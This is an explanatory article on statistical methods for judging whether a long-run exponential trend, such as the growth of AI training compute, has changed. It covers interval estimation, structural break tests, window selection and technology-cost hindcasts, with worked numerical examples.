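# Testing long-run exponential trends against recent data

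## Long-run growth trends and what a recent check asks of them

In an exponential trend, a quantity grows by about the same factor every year. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Forecasters like such trends because they need only the latest value and the yearly factor to calculate a figure for any later date. However, an error in the factor compounds with every year of the forecast.

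Suppose a quantity has grown 4x a year for a decade, but seems to have grown only 2.5x a year over the last two years. Five more years at 4x would multiply the latest value by 1,024, while five years at 2.5x would multiply it by 98. If the last two years had looked faster, say 6x, the multiple at that rate would be 7,776. A forecaster who keeps using 4x may be extending a trend that has ended, but switching to the recent rate may mean extending random variation, because two years of data seldom determine a growth rate precisely.

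### Fitting a line to logarithms

On an ordinary graph an exponential trend looks flat for most of its length and then almost vertical. Logarithms straighten it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, as Duke University's *The logarithm transformation*, a page of course notes on forecasting, explains, so a quantity that multiplies by a constant number each year has a logarithm that rises by a constant amount. The forecaster fits a straight line to those logarithms by least squares:

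ln y = a + b·t

Here y is the quantity, t is time in years, a is the level at the starting date and b is the slope. In this log-linear fit, the growth factor, the number by which the quantity multiplies in a year, is e^b, and the doubling time is (ln 2)/b years. Because the fit uses logarithms, it measures every miss as a ratio, so a point at half the line's value counts as much as a point at double.

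When growth is slow, the slope of a quantity's natural logarithm is close to its percentage growth rate. In the Duke notes, the logarithm of car sales rises from about 1.5 to 4.0 over 25 years, which is a slope of 0.1 a year, or roughly 10% annual growth. The approximation fails when growth is fast. A quantity that quadruples every year has a slope of 1.39 but grows by 300% a year, so people who study fast trends quote growth factors or doubling times instead.

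The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual growth factor). Growth of 4x a year therefore means a doubling every six months, and a doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5x a year. Small differences in doubling time can correspond to large differences in long-run growth. Going from 4x to 5x a year shortens the doubling time only from 6.0 to 5.2 months, but after ten years the faster series is about nine times higher.

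### Slope, position and forecast

Asking whether a trend still holds can mean asking whether the recent slope equals the old slope, whether recent points lie on an extension of the old line, or whether forecasts from the old line were accurate to within the range the forecaster stated. Only the last meaning includes a claim about accuracy, and it underlies the economists' term "forecast failure", which Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Modelling our Changing World*, use for forecasts that go badly wrong relative to their expected accuracy.

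An invented series shows how the answers differ. A quantity starts at 1 and grows 4x a year, with 200 observations spread evenly over ten years, 90% of them within a factor of 3 of the trend line. The line reaches 1.05 million in year 10 and, if extended, 4.2 million in year 11 and 16.8 million in year 12. There is one new observation at each of the two later dates.

| What happens | Year 11 (millions) | Year 12 (millions) | Recent growth | Position against the old line | Stated range |
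|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off drop | 1.05 | 4.2 | 4x | A quarter of it, both times | A factor of 3: both outside |
| Ordinary scatter | 8.4 | 8.4 | None | Double, then half | A factor of 3: both inside |
| Range too narrow | 6.3 | 25.2 | 4x | 1.5 times, both times | A factor of 1.2: both outside |

After a one-off drop, the slope is unchanged but every forecast is too high. The forecaster should keep the growth factor and start from the lower level. With ordinary scatter, growth seems to have stopped, but both points are as close to the line as most of the older ones, so the forecast can stay as it is. When the true growth factor is 4x a year, this much scatter means that two observations a year apart will show growth between 0.85x and 19x nine times out of ten. In the last row, nothing is wrong with the trend, but the forecaster has claimed too much precision.

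### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about a fixed but unknown number, such as the true slope of a line or its true height at a given date. A prediction interval expresses uncertainty about a value that nobody has observed yet. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes the terms for this reason and notes that other writers use "confidence interval" for both.

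For a straight-line fit the formulae, which course notes from McGill University set out in matrix form, differ by a single term:

confidence interval: line ± t·s·√h

prediction interval: line ± t·s·√(1 + h)

In these formulae, s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, and t is now a multiplier that depends on the desired coverage, about 1.65 for a 90% interval from a large sample. h equals 1/n plus a term that grows with the square of the distance between the forecast date and the middle of the data. More observations push h towards zero, but the 1 under the second root stays because it represents the scatter of the single new point, which more past data can't reduce.

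In the invented series, h is only 0.034 at year 12, so the confidence interval for the line extends by a factor of 1.23 either way, while the prediction interval for a new observation extends by a factor of 3.1. The limits are factors because the forecaster computes them in logarithms and converts them back. The forecaster in the last row of the table printed the confidence interval for the line as if it were the range for the next observation.

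Even a correct prediction interval tends to be too narrow. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), a post on a statistics blog, lists five sources of forecast error: random variation in individual values, error in the estimated parameters, uncertainty about settings such as how many past values the model uses, doubt about whether the model was right for the past, and doubt about whether it will stay right. According to the post, a confidence interval usually covers only the error in the parameters, whereas a prediction interval should cover all five.

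The usual formulae fall short of that because they assume a known and unchanging model. Chatfield gives this as a main reason why errors on new data are typically larger than those of the original fit, often by a good deal. *Forecast Combination* (2016), from the same blog, mentions a study in which intervals meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so only 71% to 87% of the time. According to the University of Texas's *Using Statistics*, a prediction interval depends more heavily than a confidence interval on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, because averaging over a large sample reduces the effect of non-normal errors on the fitted line but not on a single new point.

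One miss among a dozen forecasts is weak evidence against a trend. Chatfield warns that when each month of a year has its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. It would be 46% if the months were independent.

Many studies of AI trends get their confidence intervals from the bootstrap. The analyst draws a random sample from the existing data, allowing repeats, refits the line, and does this hundreds of times to see how much the slope varies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, did this 500 times for the amount of computation used to train them and got a median growth factor of 4.17x a year, with the middle 80% of the refitted slopes between 3.74x and 4.62x. Such an interval describes uncertainty in the slope over the period studied. It does not give a likely range for the next model or account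 for changes in the growth process after the data end.

### Breaks in the series and breaks in the measurement

A break is a date at which the process behind a series changes. One kind is a level shift, a one-off jump or drop after which growth may resume at the old slope. For example, a factory might lose half its machines in a fire and then expand at its former rate. Another kind is a kink, where the line stays connected but its slope changes, as when the factory keeps all its machines but starts adding new ones at half the former rate.

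Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, modelled the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in the level of many American economic series, and the oil price shock of 1973 as a change in the slope of postwar national product. The growth of training computation shows a change in slope without any visible jump in level. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covers 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, the doubling time was 17 to 29 months until about 2010, after which the slope steepened. The data only loosely determine the date of this change, since moving the start of the later era from 2010 to 2012 barely changed the results.

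Soon after a break, a drop and a kink can be impossible to tell apart. In the invented series, the value in year 12 is 4.2 million whether the series drops to a quarter of the trend line or a kink in year 10 cuts its annual growth from 4x to 2x. By year 13 the values differ, at 16.8 million after the drop and 8.4 million after the kink, but scatter of a factor of 3 easily hides this twofold gap.

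Perron studied the related question of whether a series returns to its trend line after a disturbance or whether each disturbance shifts its path permanently. Statisticians say the second kind of series has a unit root. The two kinds call for different forecasts. In the ordinary-scatter case above, the value for year 12 was half the trend value. The best forecast for year 13 is the trend value of 67 million if deviations fade, but 34 million, projected from the latest value, if they persist. Perron showed that standard tests cannot rule out a unit root when a series actually follows a stable trend with one break. Once he allowed for the 1929 break, he could reject the unit root in 11 of 14 series.

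Perron's conclusion depends on treating the crash and the oil shock as events from outside the process that generates the data, an assumption Zivot and Andrews dispute in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. Their objection also matters to anyone who picks the date of a trend change by looking at a graph. Searching many dates will turn up an apparent break more often than testing one date chosen beforehand, so formal tests have to correct for the search.

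A series can also break when nothing in the world has changed. If a city extends its boundary to take in three suburbs, its recorded population jumps overnight although nobody has moved. Such a change of measurement scale produces a false level shift if the new definition adds a fixed proportion, or a false kink if the proportion grows from year to year. No test on the numbers alone can separate these from real breaks. The analyst has to know how the measurements were made and, ideally, have some years measured under both definitions.

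### Training compute, and which models count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform on decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.)

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so analysts estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an early survey, used two methods. Where a research paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations needed to run one training example through the model and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. It then tripled the result to include the work of adjusting the model. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of that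 speed it assumed the chips achieved, typically a third. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network that trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, the methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, so AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet.

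OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of 2 or 3 for systems after 2012, and within a factor of ten or so for older ones. Such errors hardly matter to a trend that spans a factor of a billion, but they matter in a short recent window, because a factor of 2 is six months of growth at 4x a year. Changing how operations are counted can cause a similar error. OpenAI counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so an analyst who began counting the pair as one halfway through a series would create a false drop of half.

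The choice of models also affects the slope. OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. It separately listed some important results that used little compute, including *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while a machine-translation system in the main sample used 79, nearly 900 times as much. A line fitted to all models runs through the middle of this spread, so its slope can fall if many small models enter the data, even while the largest runs keep growing at the same rate.

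*Frontier training compute* (Poleg) charts the running maximum, which is the largest estimated training run up to each month. A running maximum never falls. It stays flat between records and then jumps, so a recent window that ends just before a new record looks like a slowdown. It also contains few separate observations and is biased towards overestimates, because an inflated figure can hold the record for years and an underestimated run may never appear. The maximum also rises when more developers take part, even if the typical model stays the same size. With the scatter of the invented series, the largest of 100 models is on average nearly twice the size of the largest of 10.

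Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at its release. From 2010 to May 2024, the training compute of these models grew 5.3x a year, compared with 4.1x for all notable models, a wider group that includes highly cited and historically important ones. Epoch previously counted a model as frontier if its training compute was a set distance above the average for its two-year period. That definition gives 3.7x a year when applied to the same database over the same years. A reader who compared an old figure of 3.7x with a new one of 5.3x would see a sharp acceleration that came entirely from the change in definition.

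## The tests and how much a short window can detect

Even after an analyst has decided which models to include and how to measure them, a short window may contain too little information to show whether growth has changed. The amount of information depends on the number of observations, their scatter and the length of the window. One formula combines these three factors, and the analyst can use it before choosing a test.

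### The standard error of a slope

The standard error of a slope is the typical distance between the fitted slope and the true one. Least squares calculates the slope as

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where yᵢ is the logarithm of an observation, tᵢ is its date and t̄ is the average date. Observations near the ends of the window carry the most weight. If each observation scatters independently around the true line with standard deviation s, the variance of b is s² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². For n points spread evenly over T years, the average squared distance from the middle of the window is close to T²/12, so the sum is about nT²/12. The square root of the variance is then

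standard error of b = s·√(12/n) / T

Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, derived the same result for ecologists who count animals at regular intervals. The exact formula has n(n + 1)(n − 1) instead of the approximation's n³, which changes the standard error by less than 1% for eight points.

A longer window helps in two ways, because its points lie farther apart and there are more of them. If r models appear each year, then n = rT and the formula becomes

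standard error of b = s·√(12/r) / T^1.5

Halving the window therefore multiplies the error by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) gives the same exponent for monthly environmental records such as ozone measurements.

Suppose developers release eight models a year, and the base-10 logarithm of training compute scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.4, a factor of 2.5. In a one-year window, the standard error of the slope is 0.4 × √(12/8), or 0.49. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × 0.49 = 0.96 either side of the slope, which is a factor of about 9. An estimate of 4x a year would therefore be compatible with anything from 0.44x, where compute more than halves each year, to 36x. This assumes that the analyst knows the scatter from older data. Estimating it from the same eight models would raise the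 factor to nearly 16.

### How long the window has to be

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. Suppose growth has fallen from 4x to 2x a year, a difference of 0.301 in the base-10 slope, and treat the long-run slope of 4x as known. A test at the 5% level detects a change when the estimated slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from the old one. Power of 80% requires a true difference 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold, or 2.80 standard errors in total, so the standard error can be at most 0.301/2.80 = 0.107. The standard error is 0.49/T^1.5 for a window of T years, so the window must last about 2.75 years and contain 22 models.

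| Window (years) | Models | 95% uncertainty in the growth factor, either way | Chance of detecting a fall from 4x to 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 520x | 6% |
| 1 | 8 | 9.1x | 9% |
| 2 | 16 | 2.2x | 41% |
| 3 | 24 | 1.5x | 89% |
| 4 | 32 | 1.3x | Over 99% |

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. With the same scatter and release rate, telling 4x from 3x takes 4.9 years, and telling 4x from 5x takes 5.9. Doubling the number of models per year only shortens the 2.75 years to 2.2, while halving the scatter shortens them to 1.7. If the analyst has to estimate the old slope from an earlier window of equal length, each window must last about 3.5 years.

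Surveys of wild animals have the same limit. Aerial counts of California's sea otters varied by about 13% from flight to flight, according to Gerrodette. Five annual surveys with one flight each would have a 72% chance of detecting growth of 10% a year, but only a 40% chance of detecting a steady rise totaling 30%.

These calculations assume independent errors. Models from one developer may share a computing cluster or a design, so several releases in a row can be above the trend for the same reason. Weatherhead and colleagues show that when each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the standard error of the slope is 1.73 times as large as it is with independent errors. The time needed to detect a trend then rises by about 44%, from 2.75 years to about four. Errors that accumulate from one observation to the next, as in a series with a unit root, increase the time further.

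A break in measurement also makes a trend harder to detect, because the analyst has to estimate the size of the jump along with the slope. For environmental records, Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that a sudden level shift, such as one from a new instrument, can increase the number of years needed to detect a trend by 50% or more.

### A known break date

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out tests of whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. In the most familiar version, the analyst names a break date and fits the data twice, once with a single line and once with separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

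F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and S₂ is the sum around the two lines. The 2 is the number of extra parameters (a second level and a second slope), and the 4 is the total number of parameters in the two lines.

In an example with 80 models released evenly over ten years, the fitted growth factor is 4x a year for the first eight years and 2x a year for the last two, and the lines happen to meet at year 8. Two lines leave a residual sum of squares of 12.00, and one line leaves 12.99. F is 3.13, just above the 5% threshold of 3.12, so the Chow test rejects a constant trend. If the trend had not changed, an F at least this large would occur in 4.9% of such series (p = 0.049).

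The slope of the last two years differs from 4x by only 1.7 standard errors, which would not have been enough by itself to show a change in trend. The Chow test also accounts for how far the recent points have fallen below the old line. Forcing the two lines to meet at year 8 leaves only one extra parameter and lowers the p-value to 0.014. But it also rules out a level shift, so a one-off drop in compute would look like slower growth.

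The usual threshold for F is valid when errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same scatter before and after the break. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends the related Wald test when the scatter may differ. With only two observations after the break, a line passes through both exactly, so the comparison of slopes contains no information about chance variation.

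Chow's framework has another version for such cases. The analyst fits the old data alone and then measures how much the residual sum grows when m new points join the fit:

F = [(S_all − S_old)/m] / [S_old/(n_old − 2)]

For a single new point, this is the same as checking whether it falls inside the prediction interval. Dufour (1980), *Dummy variables and predictive tests*, shows a convenient way to check several new points individually by giving each its own indicator variable. This version can run on very few points, but it is less sensitive to a small deviation that all of them share. In the example, if 9.79 of the 12.00 comes from the first eight years, it gives an F of 1.27 for the last 16 models, well below the 5% threshold of about 1.81.

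### An unknown break date

Analysts seldom know the break date in advance, and one who picked year 8 from a graph needs a test that corrects for the search. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out such tests. For the sup-F test, the analyst calculates the Chow statistic for every candidate date and keeps the largest value. ("Sup" is short for supremum, which here just means the maximum.)

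The threshold for this largest value is higher than for a single date. Andrews (2003) recalculated the thresholds in a corrigendum, using the Wald scale, which for the Chow statistic means F times the number of parameters tested. With two parameters, the 5% threshold is 5.97 for one date fixed in the middle of the sample and 11.72 for a search over the middle 70%. The example's statistic is 6.27 on this scale. That exceeds the 5% threshold if the analyst chose year 8 beforehand, but if a search found year 8, it falls short of even the 10% threshold of 10.00.

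In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) measured how searching for a break date affects test results for postwar American output, the series in which Perron put a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock. Christiano generated 1,000 artificial series of 158 quarters each from a model with no trend break, ran the Chow test on every possible date in each, and compared the results with those for actual output.

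The textbook 5% threshold for F was 3.1. In the artificial series, F at a single date in the middle of the sample exceeded 3.1 about 20% of the time, and the correct threshold for that date was 5.5. When the analyst instead picked the date with the largest F, the correct threshold rose to 10.2. In the real data, F exceeded the textbook threshold at five separate dates, but its largest value was 6.14, which a search would exceed in a little over 40% of series without a break.

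Simulation of this kind is also safer for growth trends. Hansen notes that the tabulated thresholds assume explanatory variables whose distribution stays the same through time. A trend line breaks this assumption because its explanatory variable is time itself. The thresholds also rely on large samples. In Hansen's example, a model of American GDP with seven parameters and about fifty years of quarterly data, the table gave a p-value of 0.008, while a bootstrap suited to the problem gave 0.106.

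The search also has to leave out the ends of the series, because a line fitted to a handful of points is too unstable to compare. The manual page *estat sbsingle* for Stata, a statistics program, repeats Andrews's advice to omit 15% at each end when the researcher has no better information. In a ten-year series with a steady release rate, the search would then miss any break in the last year and a half. Hansen remarks that the test has little power near the end of the sample, although this is the critical period for forecasting.

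Andrews's *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* offers a method for periods as short as one observation. As Hansen describes it, the analyst calculates a measure of misfit for the recent window and for every earlier stretch of the same length. The p-value is the share of earlier stretches that fit at least as badly as the recent window. The method doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it does need a long history. With 64 earlier models and 16 recent ones, there are 49 earlier stretches, but most overlap heavily, and at most four can be chosen that have no models in common.

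*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) gives the theory for estimating break dates and testing the number of breaks when a series may have more than one. An estimated date can be very uncertain. In Hansen's lecture, the best-fitting break date for the American GDP model is the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gives a 90% interval from 1981 to 2011.

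### Choosing between one line and two with BIC

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, gives each candidate model a score without setting a significance level. For a regression with normal errors it is

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + q·ln n

where S is the sum of squared residuals and q is the number of fitted parameters. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second charges ln n for each parameter. The model with the lowest score wins.

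In the example, fitting two lines instead of one lowers the first term of BIC by 80 × ln(12.99/12.00), or 6.3. The two extra parameters raise the penalty by 2 × ln 80, or 8.8, so the single trend has the lower BIC even though the Chow test rejected it. Counting the break date as another fitted parameter brings the added penalty to 13.1.

BIC is less strict on short series. If growth hasn't changed and the analyst fixes the break date in advance, BIC wrongly selects two lines in 1.6% of series with 80 observations and in 35% of series with eight, four on each side of the break. Searching over dates makes false breaks more common still. On a short series, then, a better score for two lines is very weak evidence of a break unless the difference in scores is large.

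Analysts can also use BIC to choose the number of breaks. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) does this with Bai and Perron's method, allowing up to three breaks at least ten observations apart. At eight models a year, collecting ten observations takes 15 months. BIC only ranks the trends that analysts fit, so if growth has slowed gradually, a single line and a sharp break may both describe it poorly.

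### Cross-validation and hindcasts

Another approach is to score models by their forecasts. In expanding-window cross-validation, the analyst fits the line to the first stretch of the data, forecasts the next observation and records the error, then adds that observation to the fit and repeats until the end of the series. The average squared error measures how well the method would have worked as the data came in. A rolling version keeps the window at a fixed length by dropping the oldest point at each step. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* calls statistics calculated in these two ways "recursive" and "rolling".

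Another way to choose how far back the data should go is cross-validation. Pesaran and Timmermann reserve the last part of the series, a quarter of it in their simulations, for scoring forecasts. For each possible starting date, they forecast every reserved observation from a line fitted to the data from that date up to the observation just before the one being forecast. They keep the starting date with the lowest average squared error. They suggest fitting to at least two or three times as many observations as there are parameters, which means at least four to six for a straight line.

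The method doesn't require normal errors or a known break date, but it assumes that whatever forecast well in the scoring period will continue to. A long scoring period favors forecasting methods that worked before a recent change, while the ranking in a short one depends largely on chance. Suppose growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, and an analyst extends the old 4x line, known exactly, for one year after the change. The average squared error of the forecasts rises from 0.16 to 0.19. With eight models in the year, that average varies by about 0.08 by chance, so the rise would go unnoticed.

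A hindcast is a forecast of a past date made using only earlier data. The analyst then scores it against what happened. Forecasters use hindcasts to judge accuracy at the horizon they care about, since a method that predicts the next model well may still be far off after five years. However, a long horizon leaves few trials. In a ten-year series, if each fit needs four years of data and each forecast runs for five, the forecasts can only start between year 4 and year 5, so they all cover nearly the same period and amount to little more than one test. Hindsight can still affect the result if the forecaster chose an exponential curve, or a particular list of models, after seeing how the series turned out.

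### Tests that find no change

A common claim is that recent growth is "not significantly different" from the long-run trend. With one year of data at the scatter used here, the test gives that result 95% of the time when growth is still 4x and 91% of the time when it has fallen to 2x. Since the result is almost equally likely either way, it is hardly evidence for the old trend. With three years of data, the figures are 95% and 11%, so the same result is real evidence against a fall to 2x. Gerrodette notes more generally that power matters for interpreting a test that fails to reject.

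A confidence interval for the recent growth factor is more informative, because it shows which changes the data rule out. To support a claim that growth is still between 3x and 5x, the whole interval has to lie inside that range. With eight models a year, this takes about 4.6 years of data, even if the estimate is exactly 4x.

Significant results from short windows exaggerate how much growth has changed. In the one-year window, the test rejects 4x only if the estimate is below 0.44x or above 36x. If true growth is 2x, every significant estimate is therefore off by a factor of more than four, and about one in 19 shows an acceleration instead of a slowdown.

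Results near the end of a series can also change as new data arrive. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* looked for a slowdown in labour productivity after 1990 and found mixed evidence. The conclusions varied considerably from year to year, partly because statisticians revised the figures and partly because new observations changed how the supposed breaks looked.

### Windows chosen after seeing the data

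Choosing the start of a recent window by eye has the same effect as searching for a break date, and it distorts the estimated slope as well as the p-value. If eight models in a one-year window lie exactly on a 4x trend, except that the first used 2.5 times the trend amount, the fitted growth factor falls to 2.2x. An analyst who suspects a slowdown will naturally start the window at an unusually large model, because growth seems to stop there. Starting at an unusually small model makes growth seem to accelerate.

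Fixing the start date before looking at the results removes this bias. An analyst who has already seen the results can show the slope for every reasonable start date, or simulate the search on artificial series, as Christiano did. The simulation has to choose dates the same way the analyst did. Christiano concedes that this is hard, since people often choose a date by looking at a graph or following someone else's suggestion, and the correct threshold depends heavily on how the date was chosen.

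### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann show that discarding all the data from before a break often makes forecasts worse, even when there is good evidence of the break. The old data introduce bias because they come from a period with a different growth rate, but they also reduce variance because they make the sample larger. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so keeping old data lowers the error when it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

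The series of 80 models illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the growth factor was 4x until two years ago and then fell to either 3x or 2x, with no jump in the trend line itself. The table shows the typical error in estimates of the current growth factor, expressed as a multiple in either direction.

| Data in the fit | Growth fell to 3x | Growth fell to 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 years | 1.49 | 1.49 |
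| Last 3 years | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Last 4 years | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| All 10 years | 1.30 | 1.86 |

After the smaller change, even the full ten-year line estimates current growth better than the two years after the break do, although most of its data predate the break. After the larger change, the ten-year line gives a poor estimate, but adding one earlier year to the two-year window still improves the estimate. In the regressions that Pesaran and Timmermann analyse, old data help most when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the scatter increases at the break.

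But to find the best window exactly, the forecaster would need to know the date and size of the break. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations of 100 observations, the estimated date averaged 16 for a small break at observation 25, and 62 for large breaks at observation 75. With estimates this inaccurate, a method that tried to calculate the best mix of old and new data generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break.

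In those simulations, averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths, without trying to date the break, worked best for small breaks. For large breaks, it was better to estimate the date first. Hansen writes that there is no good theory of how to forecast when there are breaks, and recommends splitting the sample at the estimated date and adding economic judgment. The simulated series had 100 to 200 observations, but a recent window of AI models may have ten.

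## Hindcasts on older technologies

Older technologies have short records too, often only 15 or 20 annual figures each, but dozens of these records exist. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested exponential trends on many technologies at once. They collected yearly costs for 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The average annual decline ranged from 1% for carbon black, a pigment, to 57% for DNA sequencing. They then made hindcasts from every possible year in each record.

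### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond do not treat costs as independent scatter around a fixed line. They assume that each year's cost starts from the previous year's:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation s. This model, a random walk with drift, has a unit root, so shocks do not fade. Most records are too short for a useful unit-root test, but Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk forecasts more accurately on average than a fitted line, especially at short horizons.

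To estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes, the forecaster subtracts the first logarithm from the last and divides by m. The values in between cancel out. The forecast for h years ahead is the latest value plus h times the estimated drift, μ̂, and its error has two parts:

error = h·(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of the next h shocks)

The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is s²/m, and multiplying the drift by h raises that to h²s²/m. The h future shocks contribute s² each, or hs² in total. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

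error variance = s²·(h + h²/m)

Suppose the annual noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in base-10 logarithms and the forecast runs five years ahead. With a five-year window, the variance is 0.04 × (5 + 25/5) = 0.4 and its square root is 0.63, so the typical error is a factor of 10^0.63, or 4.3. With a fourteen-year window, the typical error is a factor of 3.3. The table compares these errors with those of a line fitted to annual values that scatter independently with the same standard deviation.

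| Yearly changes in the fit | Typical five-year error, random walk | Typical five-year error, independent scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3x | 2.6x |
| 14 | 3.3x | 1.8x |
| 30 | 3.0x | 1.7x |
| Unlimited | 2.8x | 1.6x |

Lengthening the window from 5 to 14 years cuts the logarithmic error by 18% for the random walk and by 40% for independent scatter. The error falls less for the random walk for two reasons. First, the drift estimate improves slowly. Its standard error is s/√m, so doubling the window divides it by 1.4. Under independent scatter, doubling the window divides the standard error of the slope by 2.8. Second, future shocks accumulate, so even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would typically miss by a factor of 2.8 after five years.

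Under a random walk with annual noise of 0.2, two years of data determine the annual growth factor only to within a factor of 1.9 either way, at 95% confidence. Detecting a fall from 4x to 2x a year with 80% power takes about three and a half years, even if the analyst knows the old rate and the size of the noise. More frequent measurements don't shorten this time, because the drift estimate depends only on the first and last values.

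### How well the predicted errors matched

In most of their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only the five most recent yearly changes. Such a short window gives poor forecasts, but it let them test 8,212 of them, including 6,391 for horizons of 20 years or less. They divided each error by the noise estimated from the same window so that they could pool errors for a steady product such as milk with those for a volatile one such as DNA sequencing.

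Five changes are also very few for estimating the noise. With m changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated noise, is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times what it would be if the noise were known, or twice as large when m is 5. The 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which widens it in the five-year example from a factor of 17 either way to a factor of 57.

Because these hindcasts overlap heavily, Farmer and Lafond judged the errors by simulation. They generated artificial copies of the whole dataset with the same record lengths, drifts and noise, repeated the forecasts on each copy, and checked whether the real errors were within the simulated range.

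The simple random walk failed this check. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, though they grew with the horizon in roughly the way the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond then let part of each year's shock carry over into the following year:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θ·v_{t−1}

The v terms are independent shocks, and θ is the share of each shock that carries over. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors agreed well with the actual ones at horizons of 3 to 20 years and were slightly too small at one and two years. In the worked example, this carryover raises the typical error from 4.3x to 6.4x for the five-year window and from 3.3x to 4.8x for the fourteen-year one.

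Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors. Estimates from the individual records, weighted by the number of forecasts each record supplied, average only 0.25, and the test of the error distribution rejects that value. Estimates of θ from short records are unreliable, so the difference may not matter much. The higher value could also reflect something else, such as drifts that change over time.

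The results for longer windows suggest that such changes were too small or too rare to make old data harmful. Errors shrank as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, about as much as they would with a constant drift. They behaved similarly in windows of up to 35 yearly changes, although only five technologies had records that long. Some records did contain breaks, and the measured errors include their effects. For a typical technology, the hindcasts support using the whole record rather than only its latest years.

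This evidence is somewhat too favourable to trends, because Farmer and Lafond selected technologies by their improvement over the full record, including the years they later forecast. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, is among the 13 they dropped. Their selection could also exclude a technology that improved for a while and then reversed, but a forecaster at the time would not have known to exclude it. Even among the selected technologies, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast, though the bias is not significant at horizons up to 11 years.

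Noise also varies widely between technologies. Farmer and Lafond measure it in natural logarithms, which turns the example's 0.2 into 0.46. This falls between 0.38 for DRAM, a type of computer memory, and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improve faster tend to be noisier, so confidence gained from slow-moving chemical prices does not transfer directly to fast trends. Solar panels, with noise of 0.15, had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast that the decline would continue, but still gave a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

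### Time or production as the driver

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran hindcasts of six laws for how technology costs fall, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. In their generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law replaces cumulative production with annual production, on the assumption that progress comes from economies of scale. The other three were a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag and two combinations of the simpler laws.

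Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's did worse at short horizons. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. For the remaining laws, they took the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, and found that its square root rose by about 0.025 for each extra year of horizon. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws.

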